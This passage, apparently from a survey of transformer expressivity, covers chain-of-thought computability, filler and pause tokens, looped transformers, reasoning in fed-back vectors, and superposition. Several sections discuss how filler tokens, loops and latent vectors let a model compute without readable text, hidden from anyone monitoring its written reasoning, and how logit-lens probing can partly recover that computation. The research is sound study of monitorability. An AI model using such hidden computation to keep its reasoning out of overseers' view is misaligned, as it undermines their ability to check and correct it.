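| 5 | carry | 2 | step 3 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The movements before step 5 add up to 0, so the machine is back on cell 2. It was there at steps 1 and 3, and it left a 0 at step 3. It now writes a 1, so the tape, which had changed from 01 to 10, becomes 11.

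The proof needs numbers of unlimited precision because the network must distinguish all positions, however long the computation runs. A fixed number of bits allows only finitely many position vectors, so adding them has the same effect as enlarging the alphabet. Without position vectors, this type of transformer cannot distinguish two inputs that contain the same symbols in the same proportions. Pérez and colleagues concluded that it is not Turing-complete at fixed precision.

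Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, managed with far less. Their construction works for a decoder alone, the design of current language models, and its precision grows only with the logarithm of the combined length of input and written text. The difficulty is that attention averages the head movements instead of adding them. At position i, the network therefore obtains c/i, where c is the current cell, and every position divides by a different i. Layer normalisation removes the divisor. It turns two numbers x and y into

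φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²)

which does not change if one divides both numbers by i, so φ(c/i, 1/i) = φ(c, 1). Using these vectors as query and key gives the following score for cells q and k:

φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

The score is 1 if q = k and lower otherwise. A further term favors the latest of several visits to the same cell.

The score is 0.990 for cells 2 and 3, but only five billionths below 1 for cells 100 and 101. Softmax would hardly distinguish cell 100 from cell 101, so Merrill and Sabharwal assumed saturated attention, which divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, however small the margin. They also assumed that a position cannot attend to itself and that layer normalisation can act on a selected part of a vector. These assumptions differ from standard practice, though less than those of the 2019 proof.

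### How the number of steps determines what is computable

Since one written token can stand for one step of a Turing machine, a transformer that writes t tokens can do anything that a Turing machine does in t steps. Conversely, an ordinary computer can reproduce the transformer's text. For an input of length n, it runs n + t passes, each of which compares one position with at most n + t others, so the work grows roughly as (n + t)². From these two facts and some refinements follows a scale for transformers with logarithmic precision:

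| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time; nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

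The claims about the transformer's abilities in the lower three rows depend on the assumptions about attention and normalisation. In the last row, the number of steps cannot be set in advance. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the computation ends when the network writes a special token.

Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that a transformer that writes a logarithmic number of steps cannot solve problems outside L. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lowered this bound to TC0 for transformers that use fixed-point numbers. Suppose the model writes T bits before its answer. A circuit can check all 2ᵀ possible texts at the same time, testing whether the transformer would have written each bit after the ones before it. Exactly one text passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows it. For an input of 1,000 tokens,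 ten written bits give 1,024 texts to check, which is feasible, but 1,000 written bits give about 10³⁰¹. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

With a linear number of intermediate steps, a transformer can recognise any regular language by writing down the state of a finite automaton after each symbol. Each new state depends only on the previous state and one input symbol, which the transformer looks up. A single pass cannot recognise all regular languages unless TC0 equals NC1, so under the usual conjecture that they differ, linear steps let the transformer recognise languages that a single pass cannot. Some problems need more steps with known methods. For example, deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another takes about n² steps with the standard search procedure.

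The equivalence with P is the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, but it includes computations too long to run in practice. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps means generating 100 million tokens, each with a full pass through the model. Merrill and Sabharwal expected that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would usually be impractical.

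### One token for each gate

In their main theorem, which concerns circuits rather than Turing machines, Li and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, fixed precision, and width that grows with the logarithm of the input length can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. Each token is the value of one gate. The position vector stores the next gate's type and the indices of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output.

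A small circuit can test whether x₁ is false and x₂ is true by computing (NOT x₁) AND x₂. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the transformer first writes 1 for the NOT gate. It then fetches this token and x₂, and writes 1 for the AND gate. The depth of the circuit does not matter, because the value of every finished gate becomes an input token at the first layer.

The position vectors contain the wiring, so this construction needs a different network for each input length. With polynomially many steps, it can therefore solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits, including some that no computer program can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction yields exactly P because it uses the same network at every length.

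Li and colleagues also showed that if the network can be wider, with width polynomial in n and precision logarithmic in n, T written tokens are equivalent to a circuit of about T gates, each of which can compute any function in TC0. Each pass does a large amount of parallel work, and the number of tokens determines how many passes can run in sequence.

Fixed precision is a realistic assumption because common number formats are coarse. Llama 2, a language model with a context window of 4,096 tokens, uses a 16-bit format that cannot represent the number 257. According to Li and colleagues, the model therefore cannot take an exact average over 257 positions.

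### Composing permutations with and without written steps

One of Li and colleagues' experiments used the permutations of five objects. They wrote each permutation as a list of places. For example, 2 3 4 5 1 means that the object in second place comes first, and so on, which moves the first object to the end. Here are five permutations, applied to the row 1 2 3 4 5:

| Permutation | Row afterwards |
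|---|---|
| 2 1 3 4 5 | 2 1 3 4 5 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 1 3 4 5 2 |
| 2 1 3 4 5 | 3 1 4 5 2 |
| 2 3 4 5 1 | 1 4 5 2 3 |
| 5 4 3 2 1 | 3 2 5 4 1 |

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps produces the right-hand column one number at a time. The last permutation begins with 5, so the last row begins with the fifth number of the row above, which is 3. This takes two look-ups in sequence, first in the permutation and then in the previous row. For a list of a thousand permutations, the transformer has to write more text but needs no additional layers.

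Without written steps, the transformer has to merge neighbouring permutations in rounds, one per layer. In the first round, the first two permutations combine to 1 3 4 5 2, and so do the third and fourth. The second round merges these results into 1 4 5 2 3, and the third round adds the fifth permutation to give 3 2 5 4 1. A thousand permutations take ten rounds.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers, with 512 numbers per position and eight attention heads, for a million training steps, using 64 new examples per step. Without written intermediate steps, accuracy on the permutations was mostly around 20 per cent, the same as guessing one of five numbers. With them, the transformers solved the task once they had more than a few layers.

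Li and colleagues tested whether written steps help only because they give the network more feedback in training. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, feedback on every link had made the difference between failure and success. Li and colleagues trained further transformers to output the same intermediate results at the positions of the input, without reading them back. This extra feedback was enough for adding numbers modulo 7 on lists of moderate length, a task that can be done in parallel. It was not enough for the permutations, and it did not match written steps on two other serial tasks, evaluating a circuit and repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime. With written steps, one layer sufficed for the repeated squaring. Cryptographers rely on the assumption that this kind of squaring, with suitably chosen numbers, has no parallel shortcut.

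In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the intermediate steps during training, so the transformers learned to carry out a given method and did not have to find one.

### The minimum number of steps

These constructions show how many steps are enough for a task, but fewer might do. The enumeration argument gives a first lower bound. A single pass at fixed precision stays in AC0, so if a transformer could compute the parity of n bits with T written tokens, a constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with size exponential in T, could do so by checking all possible texts. Håstad's theorem shows that such a circuit needs size exponential in some fixed power of n, so T must grow at least as fast as a power of n.

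Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, began a systematic study of the minimum chain-of-thought length for a range of algorithmic problems. Their lower bounds match the length of known methods up to logarithmic factors, so those methods can be shortened by at most such factors. A discrepancy between theory and experiment motivated the study. Parity and multiplication are in TC0, so complexity theory allows a transformer to solve them without written steps, but in experiments transformers seem to need such steps for both.

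The lower bounds may not explain why trained transformers fail at parity, because the bounds apply to hard attention. Softmax transformers with hand-built weights can compute parity in a single pass up to a chosen length, so the failure may have more to do with training.

### Softmax attention and counter machines

Until 2025, every proof that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete relied on hard or saturated attention. Softmax attention always gives some weight to the wrong cells of the Turing machine's tape, and it was unclear how it could find the right cell on a tape of any length. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoided this search by simulating a counter machine, which has a finite number of states and a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can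 compute everything that Turing machines can.

The transformer writes one token for each transition of the counter machine. To find the current value of a counter, it counts how often each kind of transition occurs in the text and multiplies by the amount that this transition adds or subtracts. Softmax attention is suited to such counting. For example, a machine can check whether the number of a's in a word is even by subtracting 2 until nothing is left:

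- If the number of a's minus twice the number of "subtract" tokens is positive, write "subtract".
- If it is 0, write "accept".

For a word with four a's, the transformer writes "subtract", "subtract", "accept". With three a's, the count goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where neither rule applies, so the transformer rejects the word. These rules are a C-RASP program, and no C-RASP program can compute parity without written steps.

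Counting loses the order of the letters, so the method cannot handle every problem. Jiang and colleagues proved that these programs cannot recognise palindromes, even with unlimited written steps. They removed this restriction by adding a fixed bias to the attention scores that depends only on the positions of the two tokens being compared. The transformer can then turn a word into numbers. For each letter in turn, it pads its text with dummy tokens until the length of the text, in binary, encodes the positions of that letter. For the word *ba*, it first pads to nine tokens. In binary, 9 is 1001, and the digits after the first 0 are 01, so the letter a appears only in second place. After doing the same for the letter b, it simulates a counter machine that starts from these lengths.

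This method is too slow to be practical, since a word of 100 letters needs a text of at least 2¹⁰¹ tokens, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Jiang and colleagues proved that softmax transformers can in principle compute anything computable, and they left how many steps this takes to future research.

With this construction, unlike earlier ones, an idealised learning procedure that prefers simple transformers would find a solution that works at every length after training on inputs up to some finite length. This procedure is not gradient descent, so Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers in the usual way. The tasks concerned prime numbers, powers of two, division, greatest common divisors and multiplication, and the training inputs had up to 100 symbols. With numbers written as repeated letters, accuracy stayed at 99.7 per cent or higher on inputs of up to 300 symbols. With binary numbers and the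 position bias, it was 100 per cent. Without the bias, accuracy on binary numbers was between 64 and 95 per cent at the training lengths and almost 0 beyond them.

### Memory outside the model

A real model has a limited context window, which limits how many steps it can write. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans combined a language model with an external memory that has no such limit. A program fetches a prompt from the memory, passes it to the model and stores the response. The program does little more than match patterns in the text, so each next step depends on the model's response. With suitable prompts and unchanged weights, Google's Flan-U-PaLM simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

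Later research did without the separate memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, let the context window move along a text while the model adds new tokens at the end. The text then works like a queue, and 2,027 rules for rewriting it are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. With one fixed prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all of these rules correctly. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt for that function.

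Universality of this kind is a weak requirement. The machine that Flan-U-PaLM simulated has only 30 combinations of state and symbol, so a table with 30 entries, or a small network of threshold gates, could replace the language model. The system is universal because it combines unlimited memory with a component that applies a few rules without error, which even a very weak model can do.

It also reveals little about how reliably a model carries out long computations. In the simulations, the model receives the same small set of prompts repeatedly. If it always gives the same response to the same prompt, checking each prompt once is enough. In ordinary use, nearly every prompt is new. If a model gets each step right with a probability of 99.9 per cent and errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without an error in about 37 per cent of cases, and 10,000 steps in less than 0.01 per cent.

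An agent, meaning a language model that can use tools such as a file system or a programming language, can leave some steps of a computation to those tools. Even if a model cannot compose a million permutations in a single pass, it can write a few lines of code that do so, and a computer will run them almost without error. The limits on a single pass therefore restrict how much serial computation the model can do between outputs, but not what the agent can compute. This restriction matters to anyone who monitors a model by reading what it writes.

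## Filler tokens, loops and reasoning in vectors, 2018 to 2026

Every token a model writes adds a serial step to its computation, but each one requires a full pass through the network, and anyone monitoring the model can read it. A network can also gain computation without readable text. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, give it more positions to compute in parallel. Running the same layers several times before each token adds serial steps, as does feeding an output vector back into the network in place of a word.

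### Dots as workspace

Suppose a user adds 100 dots after a question, and the model must answer immediately. The model doesn't generate the dots, so it can process them in the same pass as the question. Each dot has its own vector in every layer, which can collect information from the question, and the position that produces the answer can attend to all the dots. But the dots add no layers, so they add no serial steps. If the number of dots is polynomial in the length of the question, TC0 circuits can still simulate the transformer.

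Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, looked for tasks on which this workspace helps. In their main task, 3SUM, each input is a short string of digits. The transformer must decide whether any three inputs add up to zero in every place, where each place is added separately modulo 10. For the inputs A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27, one can add the inputs in pairs and look for a third that completes the sum:

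| Pair | Sum | Third input needed | Is it in the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A, C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A, D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B, C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| B, D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C, D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

Each dot can handle one row of the table. It fetches and adds two inputs in one layer, then searches for the third in the next. The answer position then checks whether any dot succeeded. Without dots, a layer of attention compares about n² pairs of positions, but the number of triples grows as n³. This suggests that a single pass without filler cannot solve long instances, but nobody has proved it.

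Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch. It learned 3SUM on six inputs with or without filler dots. On 12 inputs, it reached 100 per cent accuracy with dots and 66 per cent without them, which is close to guessing. The version without dots trained for five times as many steps.

In their other task, the transformer counts the pairs that sum to zero, but every digit has been shifted by an offset that the prompt identifies only at the end. The input positions come before this information, so they cannot use it. Accuracy was 78.7 per cent without filler, 93.6 per cent with it, and 95.1 per cent with written steps.

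The transformers learned to use the dots only under special conditions. In the successful 3SUM runs, half of the training texts contained dots, and the other half contained the sums of all pairs, written out in a fixed order. These sums gave the network feedback on the intermediate results that it can compute in parallel when given dots. Training on dots alone left accuracy on 14 inputs at about 71 per cent. When Pfau and colleagues instead used written solutions in which later steps depend on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning, the transformers failed to benefit from dots in eight of nine runs. Ordinary text contains much more of this sequential reasoning than of the parallel kind, so these results gave little reason to expect that language models would learn to use filler by themselves.

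### The exact power of padding

A transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve only problems in TC0, but for some time it was unclear whether it could solve all of them. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that it can in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), assuming saturated attention and logarithmic precision. Their proof relies on an older theorem that every problem in uniform TC0 can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, using "for some position", "for every position" and "for most pairs of positions". 3SUM, for example, becomes "for some i, some j and some k, the inputs at i, j and k are different inputs and add up to zero".

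The transformer evaluates this formula with n³ filler tokens, one for each choice of i, j and k:

1. Each token calculates from its own position which i, j and k it represents, and looks up the three inputs.
2. The feed-forward network tests whether they are different inputs that add up to zero, and stores 1 or 0.
3. To resolve "for some k", each token averages the stored results over all tokens with the same i and j. If at least one of these n results is 1, the average is at least 1/n, so the network checks whether it exceeds 1/(2n).
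4. Further layers do the same for j and then for i.

A formula with v variables takes on the order of nᵛ tokens, and the number of layers depends only on how deeply the formula is nested. Tokens in a decoder cannot attend to later ones, so the construction uses a separate copy of the tokens for each layer, and each copy attends to the one before it.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, simulate circuits directly by assigning one filler token, called a pause token, to every gate and every wire. Two transformer layers then reproduce one layer of the circuit. The first copies the value at the start of each wire into that wire's token, and the second combines the values on each gate's incoming wires in that gate's token. This again gives TC0 at logarithmic precision, and it gives exactly AC0 at fixed precision.

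London and Kanade also proved that filler tokens let fixed-precision transformers solve additional problems. Without filler, circuits whose size is at most some fixed power of the input length can simulate the transformer, but AC0 contains functions that need circuits of larger polynomial size. This argument allows a separate network for each input length. At logarithmic precision, the known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are too weak for such a proof, so it remains open whether filler tokens let those transformers solve any additional problems.

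These classes depend on few details of the network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) showed that, with polynomial padding, softmax and saturated attention lead to the same classes, as do narrow and wide networks, provided that each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. Precision determines whether the class is AC0 or TC0, but increasing it beyond logarithmic makes no difference.

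The number of tokens is a more serious limitation in practice. For an input of 1,000 symbols, a formula with three variables takes a billion filler tokens. Some problems need fewer. 3SUM needs only one token per pair of inputs, because attention can search the original list for the third. Even so, a hundred dots after a long question is far less padding than the theorems assume.

Learning remains difficult too. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute parity on strings of 20 to 300 bits. When trained only on the final answer, no version did better than chance at any length. They then gave the filler tokens intermediate targets, which were whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The hidden gates of the threshold network for parity compute these same values. With these targets, filler made parity learnable at lengths where an ordinary decoder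 failed. The decoder's accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits, even though it received intermediate targets suited to its own design.

### Filler in large language models

Pfau and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 performed equally well with and without filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics tests. But Sachin Goyal and colleagues improved performance by including pause tokens from the start of training. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) says their results show that setting aside tokens as "thinking time" can improve reasoning.

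Some later models benefit without any such training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately, either directly after the question or after the numbers from 1 to 100. Ten solved examples in the same format preceded each question. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models:

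| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained even more on arithmetic, rising from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent. But researchers cannot insert filler through its interface, so the model had to generate it, which may have affected which answers entered the comparison. GPT-5.5 scored above 98 per cent without filler, so it could have gained less than two percentage points.

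Filler tokens can raise a model's score even when the model does not compute the answer at those tokens. On variable-counting and multiplication problems, the effect on Qwen3-235B depended on the type of filler, such as animal names or Fibonacci numbers, and on how many examples came before it. In one multiplication test without examples, Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, so the model could not have worked on the question at the filler positions, yet the gain remained. They suggest that the filler may instead have changed how attention was distributed.

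*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides stronger evidence for hidden computation. One of its tasks gives the model a chain of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then asks for a value, such as 3da − 79. The model has to compute 102, 81 and 243 to reach 164. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 per cent. On a simpler addition task, dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences worked less well. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected in a decoder, where those positions cannot attend to the question.

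Brauer and colleagues then swapped the keys and values stored at the filler positions between pairs of problems that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, leaving the question unchanged. This changed the model's answer in 34.7 per cent of cases, and in 6.4 per cent the model gave the other problem's answer. Most changes only disrupted the computation, but the swap also generally made the other problem's answer much more likely, so the filler positions must have carried information specific to the problem.

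Brauer and colleagues examined what the filler dots carried by applying the model's final output step to vectors from earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. Without filler, the intermediate values of the chain appear at the answer position, with earlier values in earlier layers. With filler, the values keep that layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it. Filler thus seems to spread a single pass over more positions, as the theory predicts. Gains on a short chain of equations are consistent with the limit on serial steps, because the whole chain fits into one pass.

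Fillers hide a computation from readers of the text, but someone with access to the vectors may be able to recover it. Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate values with 82 to 94 per cent accuracy by giving a language model the words and numbers that the logit lens found. They chose tasks with clearly separate intermediate values, so the method may work less well on ordinary reasoning.

### Looping the same layers

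A looped transformer gains serial steps by running its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced this design in 2018 as the Universal Transformer, which repeats a single layer. It updates all positions at once in each round, whereas a recurrent network moves through the text one position at a time. Later versions often run some layers once at the beginning or end and repeat a block in the middle. The number of rounds can depend on the input, while the number of weights stays the same.

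In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that for every regular language, there is a looped transformer that recognises it on inputs of any length n, using about log₂ n rounds of eight layers followed by nine final layers. Under the usual conjectures, no fixed number of layers is enough for every regular language. The network merges neighbouring parts of the input in each round, as in the method for composing permutations. Bingbin Liu and colleagues had already used this method, but their network needed different weights for every length, had no residual connections and relied on special position vectors.

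With shared weights, the same layers run in every round, so the network must compute which positions should merge in the current one. Merrill and Sabharwal solved this by showing that transformers can divide whole numbers no larger than the current position. They also had to make each round erase its temporary results from the residual vector so they wouldn't interfere with the next round.

If the layers may differ from one another, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a string of length n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. So 32 layers can handle strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers can handle up to 262,144. Liu and colleagues' simplified network uses one layer per merging round, which would allow much longer strings with the same number of layers. A realistic design therefore needs more layers than the simplified one, but the number still grows only with the logarithm of the length.

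The other main theorem concerns graphs. Given n points and the links between them, a looped transformer can decide whether a path leads from one point to another. It uses n³ filler tokens in addition to its loops. After each round, it has marked all pairs of points connected by a path of at most a certain length, and this length doubles every time:

- For every i, k and j, a filler token checks whether the network has already found a path from i to k and one from k to j.
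- For every i and j, another token checks whether this succeeded for any k, and if so marks the pair as connected.

In the chain A → B → C → D → E, the network starts with the four direct links. The first round adds paths of two links, such as A to C. The second joins A to C with C to E to form the path from A to E. A graph with 1,000 points takes ten rounds, or 38 layers including those that run only once. But it also needs a billion filler tokens, so in this construction the parallel work becomes impractical long before the depth does.

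A transformer that loops a logarithmic number of times can solve graph connectivity, which probably lies outside TC0. Without loops, a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width and number of filler tokens grow polynomially, and so does one that writes only a logarithmic number of tokens. Loops do more here than written tokens because each loop passes on the vectors at all positions, while a written token passes on a single symbol.

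### How depth and width affect state tracking

Merrill and Sabharwal tested the predicted growth with ordinary transformers, whose layers did not share weights. The task was composing the same 60 permutations of five objects as in the tests of S4 and Mamba. They trained the models on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations and measured the longest length at which accuracy was at least 95 per cent. One series of transformers had 6 to 24 layers and a width of 512, and the other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024.

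For the best run of each size, the results closely followed two formulas:

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8  n = 7.2 log₂ width − 41.7

Here n is the length the transformer could handle. Adding about five layers doubled this length, while doubling the width added only about seven permutations. The second formula gives 23 permutations at a width of 512 and 30 at a width of 1,024. If this formula continued to hold at larger widths, a six-layer transformer would need a width of about 840,000 to handle 100 permutations. According to the first formula, 17 layers are enough at a width of 512.

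The measured 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the four layers in the construction with different weights. But the formulas come from one task and the best of several runs, and the experiment did not test whether a looped network would learn the same method.

### Combining loops and filler

Filler tokens make a transformer's computation wider and loops make it deeper, so using both lets it simulate larger circuits. Let TCᵈ be the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ can solve, where n is the input length. In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many filler tokens and about (log n)ᵈ loops can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, for every d ≥ 1.

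The proof uses a complete problem, as Barrington did for permutations. For TCᵈ, one such problem is evaluating a threshold circuit of this depth from a description of its gates. The transformer first uses the filler tokens to translate the given problem into this one, then uses the loops to evaluate the circuit. The translation may require logarithmic working memory, which a fixed number of layers probably cannot provide. Looped transformers can do the translation because they can solve graph connectivity.

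The classes TCᵈ for all d together form NC, the class of problems that a parallel machine with polynomially many processors can solve in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input length. Multiplying a long list of matrices is one such problem. Most researchers believe that NC does not contain all of P. If they are right, a model cannot solve P-complete problems when its number of loops is bounded by a power of the logarithm, although it can solve them by writing out polynomially many steps.

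### Trained looped language models

In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has two initial layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two final layers, so each token passes through 132 layers when the block runs 32 times. The number of repetitions varied at random during training so that users could choose it later. More repetitions improved the model's results on reasoning tests, in some cases up to the amount of computation used by a model with 50 billion parameters.

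Later that year, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They reported that these models performed similarly to ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. In their controlled experiments, looping did not increase the number of facts a model could store, but it improved its ability to combine them. This is plausible, since looping adds steps but no weights to store more facts.

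Despite these gains, a model that always runs four rounds, or always 32, is still in TC0, because it has a fixed depth and is a special case of an ordinary transformer with more layers. The theorems on regular languages and graphs require the number of rounds to grow with the input, and trained models would have to learn to use the extra rounds on longer problems. For monitoring, the number of layers run per token matters more than the complexity class, because a model with 132 can carry out longer chains of unwritten steps than one with eight.

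### Feeding vectors back

Coconut, a method that Shibo Hao and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the vector from the last layer directly as the input at the next position, without converting it into a word. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to writing words. Each vector depends on the preceding ones, so vectors add as many serial steps as the same number of written tokens, but they can carry more information. In GPT-2, the small model used in the experiments, a vector has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, compared with about 17 bits for a written token.

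Hao and colleagues trained Coconut by starting with written solutions and gradually replacing more of the steps with vectors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Coconut solved 34.1 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for written reasoning and 16.5 per cent for immediate answers. Pause tokens scored 16.4 per cent, no better than immediate answers. On an artificial logic task that requires searching a graph, Coconut scored 97.0 per cent and written reasoning 77.5 per cent. Training is slower with Coconut because each fed-back vector can be computed only after the one before it, whereas the tokens of a written solution are all known in advance and can be processed together.

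Hanlin Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 why vectors might be better for search. They constructed a two-layer transformer that finds which of two points is reachable from a starting point. If every reachable point is within D links of the start, D vectors are enough, while the standard search takes roughly n² written tokens, where n is the number of points.

The transformer represents a set of points by adding up their vectors. Suppose that links lead from A to B, from A to C, from B to D and from C to E. Write u for the vector of each point and ignore the scale:

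| Step | Vector | Points reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | u_A | A |
| 1 | u_A + u_B + u_C | A, B, C |
| 2 | u_A + u_B + u_C + u_D + u_E | A, B, C, D, E |

At each step, attention compares this sum with the starting points of all links and adds the end point of every link whose starting point is in the sum. The feed-forward network then removes small errors and gives the remaining points equal weight again. Finally, the network checks which of the two candidates is in the sum. A model that writes one point per token would have to choose B or C and return to the other later.

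The vector must be large enough to hold the sum. If the vectors of all points are exactly perpendicular, its width must be at least the number of points. The method extends every path by only one link per step, so it takes more steps than the doubling method of looped transformers, but it does not need n³ filler tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that similar sums emerged in trained models, although the training did not explicitly call for several paths at once.

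In 2025, Kevin Xu and Issei Sato made a more general comparison between written reasoning and reasoning in vectors, which they modeled with looped transformers. They proved that loops can be more efficient on problems that allow parallel work, because each round can update many results together. Written reasoning has the advantage of randomness, which a deterministic loop lacks. A language model usually chooses its tokens at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated, and these random choices make it possible to approximate some quantities that are too hard to compute exactly.

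A model that can carry out one step per vector may not learn to do so. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a model trained to reproduce the effect of written reasoning with vectors, using strictly sequential calculations in which each result depended on the one before. With two or three steps, all the intermediate results could be recovered from the vectors. On longer chains, the model did not reliably go through every step, and mainly the later results appeared. The number of vectors is therefore only an upper limit on how many steps a model performs between passages of text, and a trained model may perform far fewer.

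Unreadable reasoning can also consist of tokens. *Thinking Without Words* introduces special tokens for the model to reason with, which have no meaning in any human language. If the model chooses each of these tokens itself, they can carry results from one forward pass to the next, as written words can but filler dots can't.

The table compares the additions for an input of length n. Precision is logarithmic unless stated otherwise, and each result assumes the idealised attention used in its proof.

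| Added resource | What a transformer with it can compute |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only problems in TC0 |
| Polynomially many filler tokens, fixed precision | Exactly AC0 |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly TC0 |
| About log n loops | All regular languages; only problems in TC1 |
| About (log n)ᵈ loops and polynomially many filler tokens (d at least 1) | Exactly TCᵈ |
| D vectors fed back, with enough width | At least: which points of a graph one can reach in D links |
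| About log n written tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P |

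## How much a network of a given width can store and process, 2022 to 2026

A vector of d numbers has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, which limits how many points of a graph a transformer can track in one fed-back vector. Yet large language models appear to use far more than d features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or an intermediate result. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study that identified about twelve million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, suspected to be only a small part of the total. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network gives features directions that are only nearly perpendicular, because a vector has room for many more of those.

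### Nearly perpendicular directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct the features. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks stored all five, each as a direction pointing to one corner of a pentagon.

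One reads a feature from such a vector by taking the vector's dot product with the feature's direction. The table shows the results for a pentagon with directions A to E, each of length 1 and 72 degrees from the next.

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If only A is active, subtracting 0.31 and applying ReLU leaves a positive value for A and 0 for the others. If A and C are both active, the same steps leave a positive value only for B, which is inactive. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

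In higher dimensions there is much more room. Suppose that every direction consists of d entries, each chosen at random as 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap of two directions, meaning their dot product, then exceeds ε in absolute value with a probability of at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Since m directions form fewer than m²/2 pairs, some choice of m directions keeps every overlap at or below ε as long as

m ≤ e^(dε²/4)

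With d = 4,096, this gives about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and 6 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2.

The number of features active at once is a tighter limit. With k active features, the small overlaps add up to an error of about √(k/d) in each reading. The next table is for a million features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, where a feature counts as active if its reading exceeds 1/2.

| Active features | Typical error | Absent features misread as active |
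|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 156,000 |

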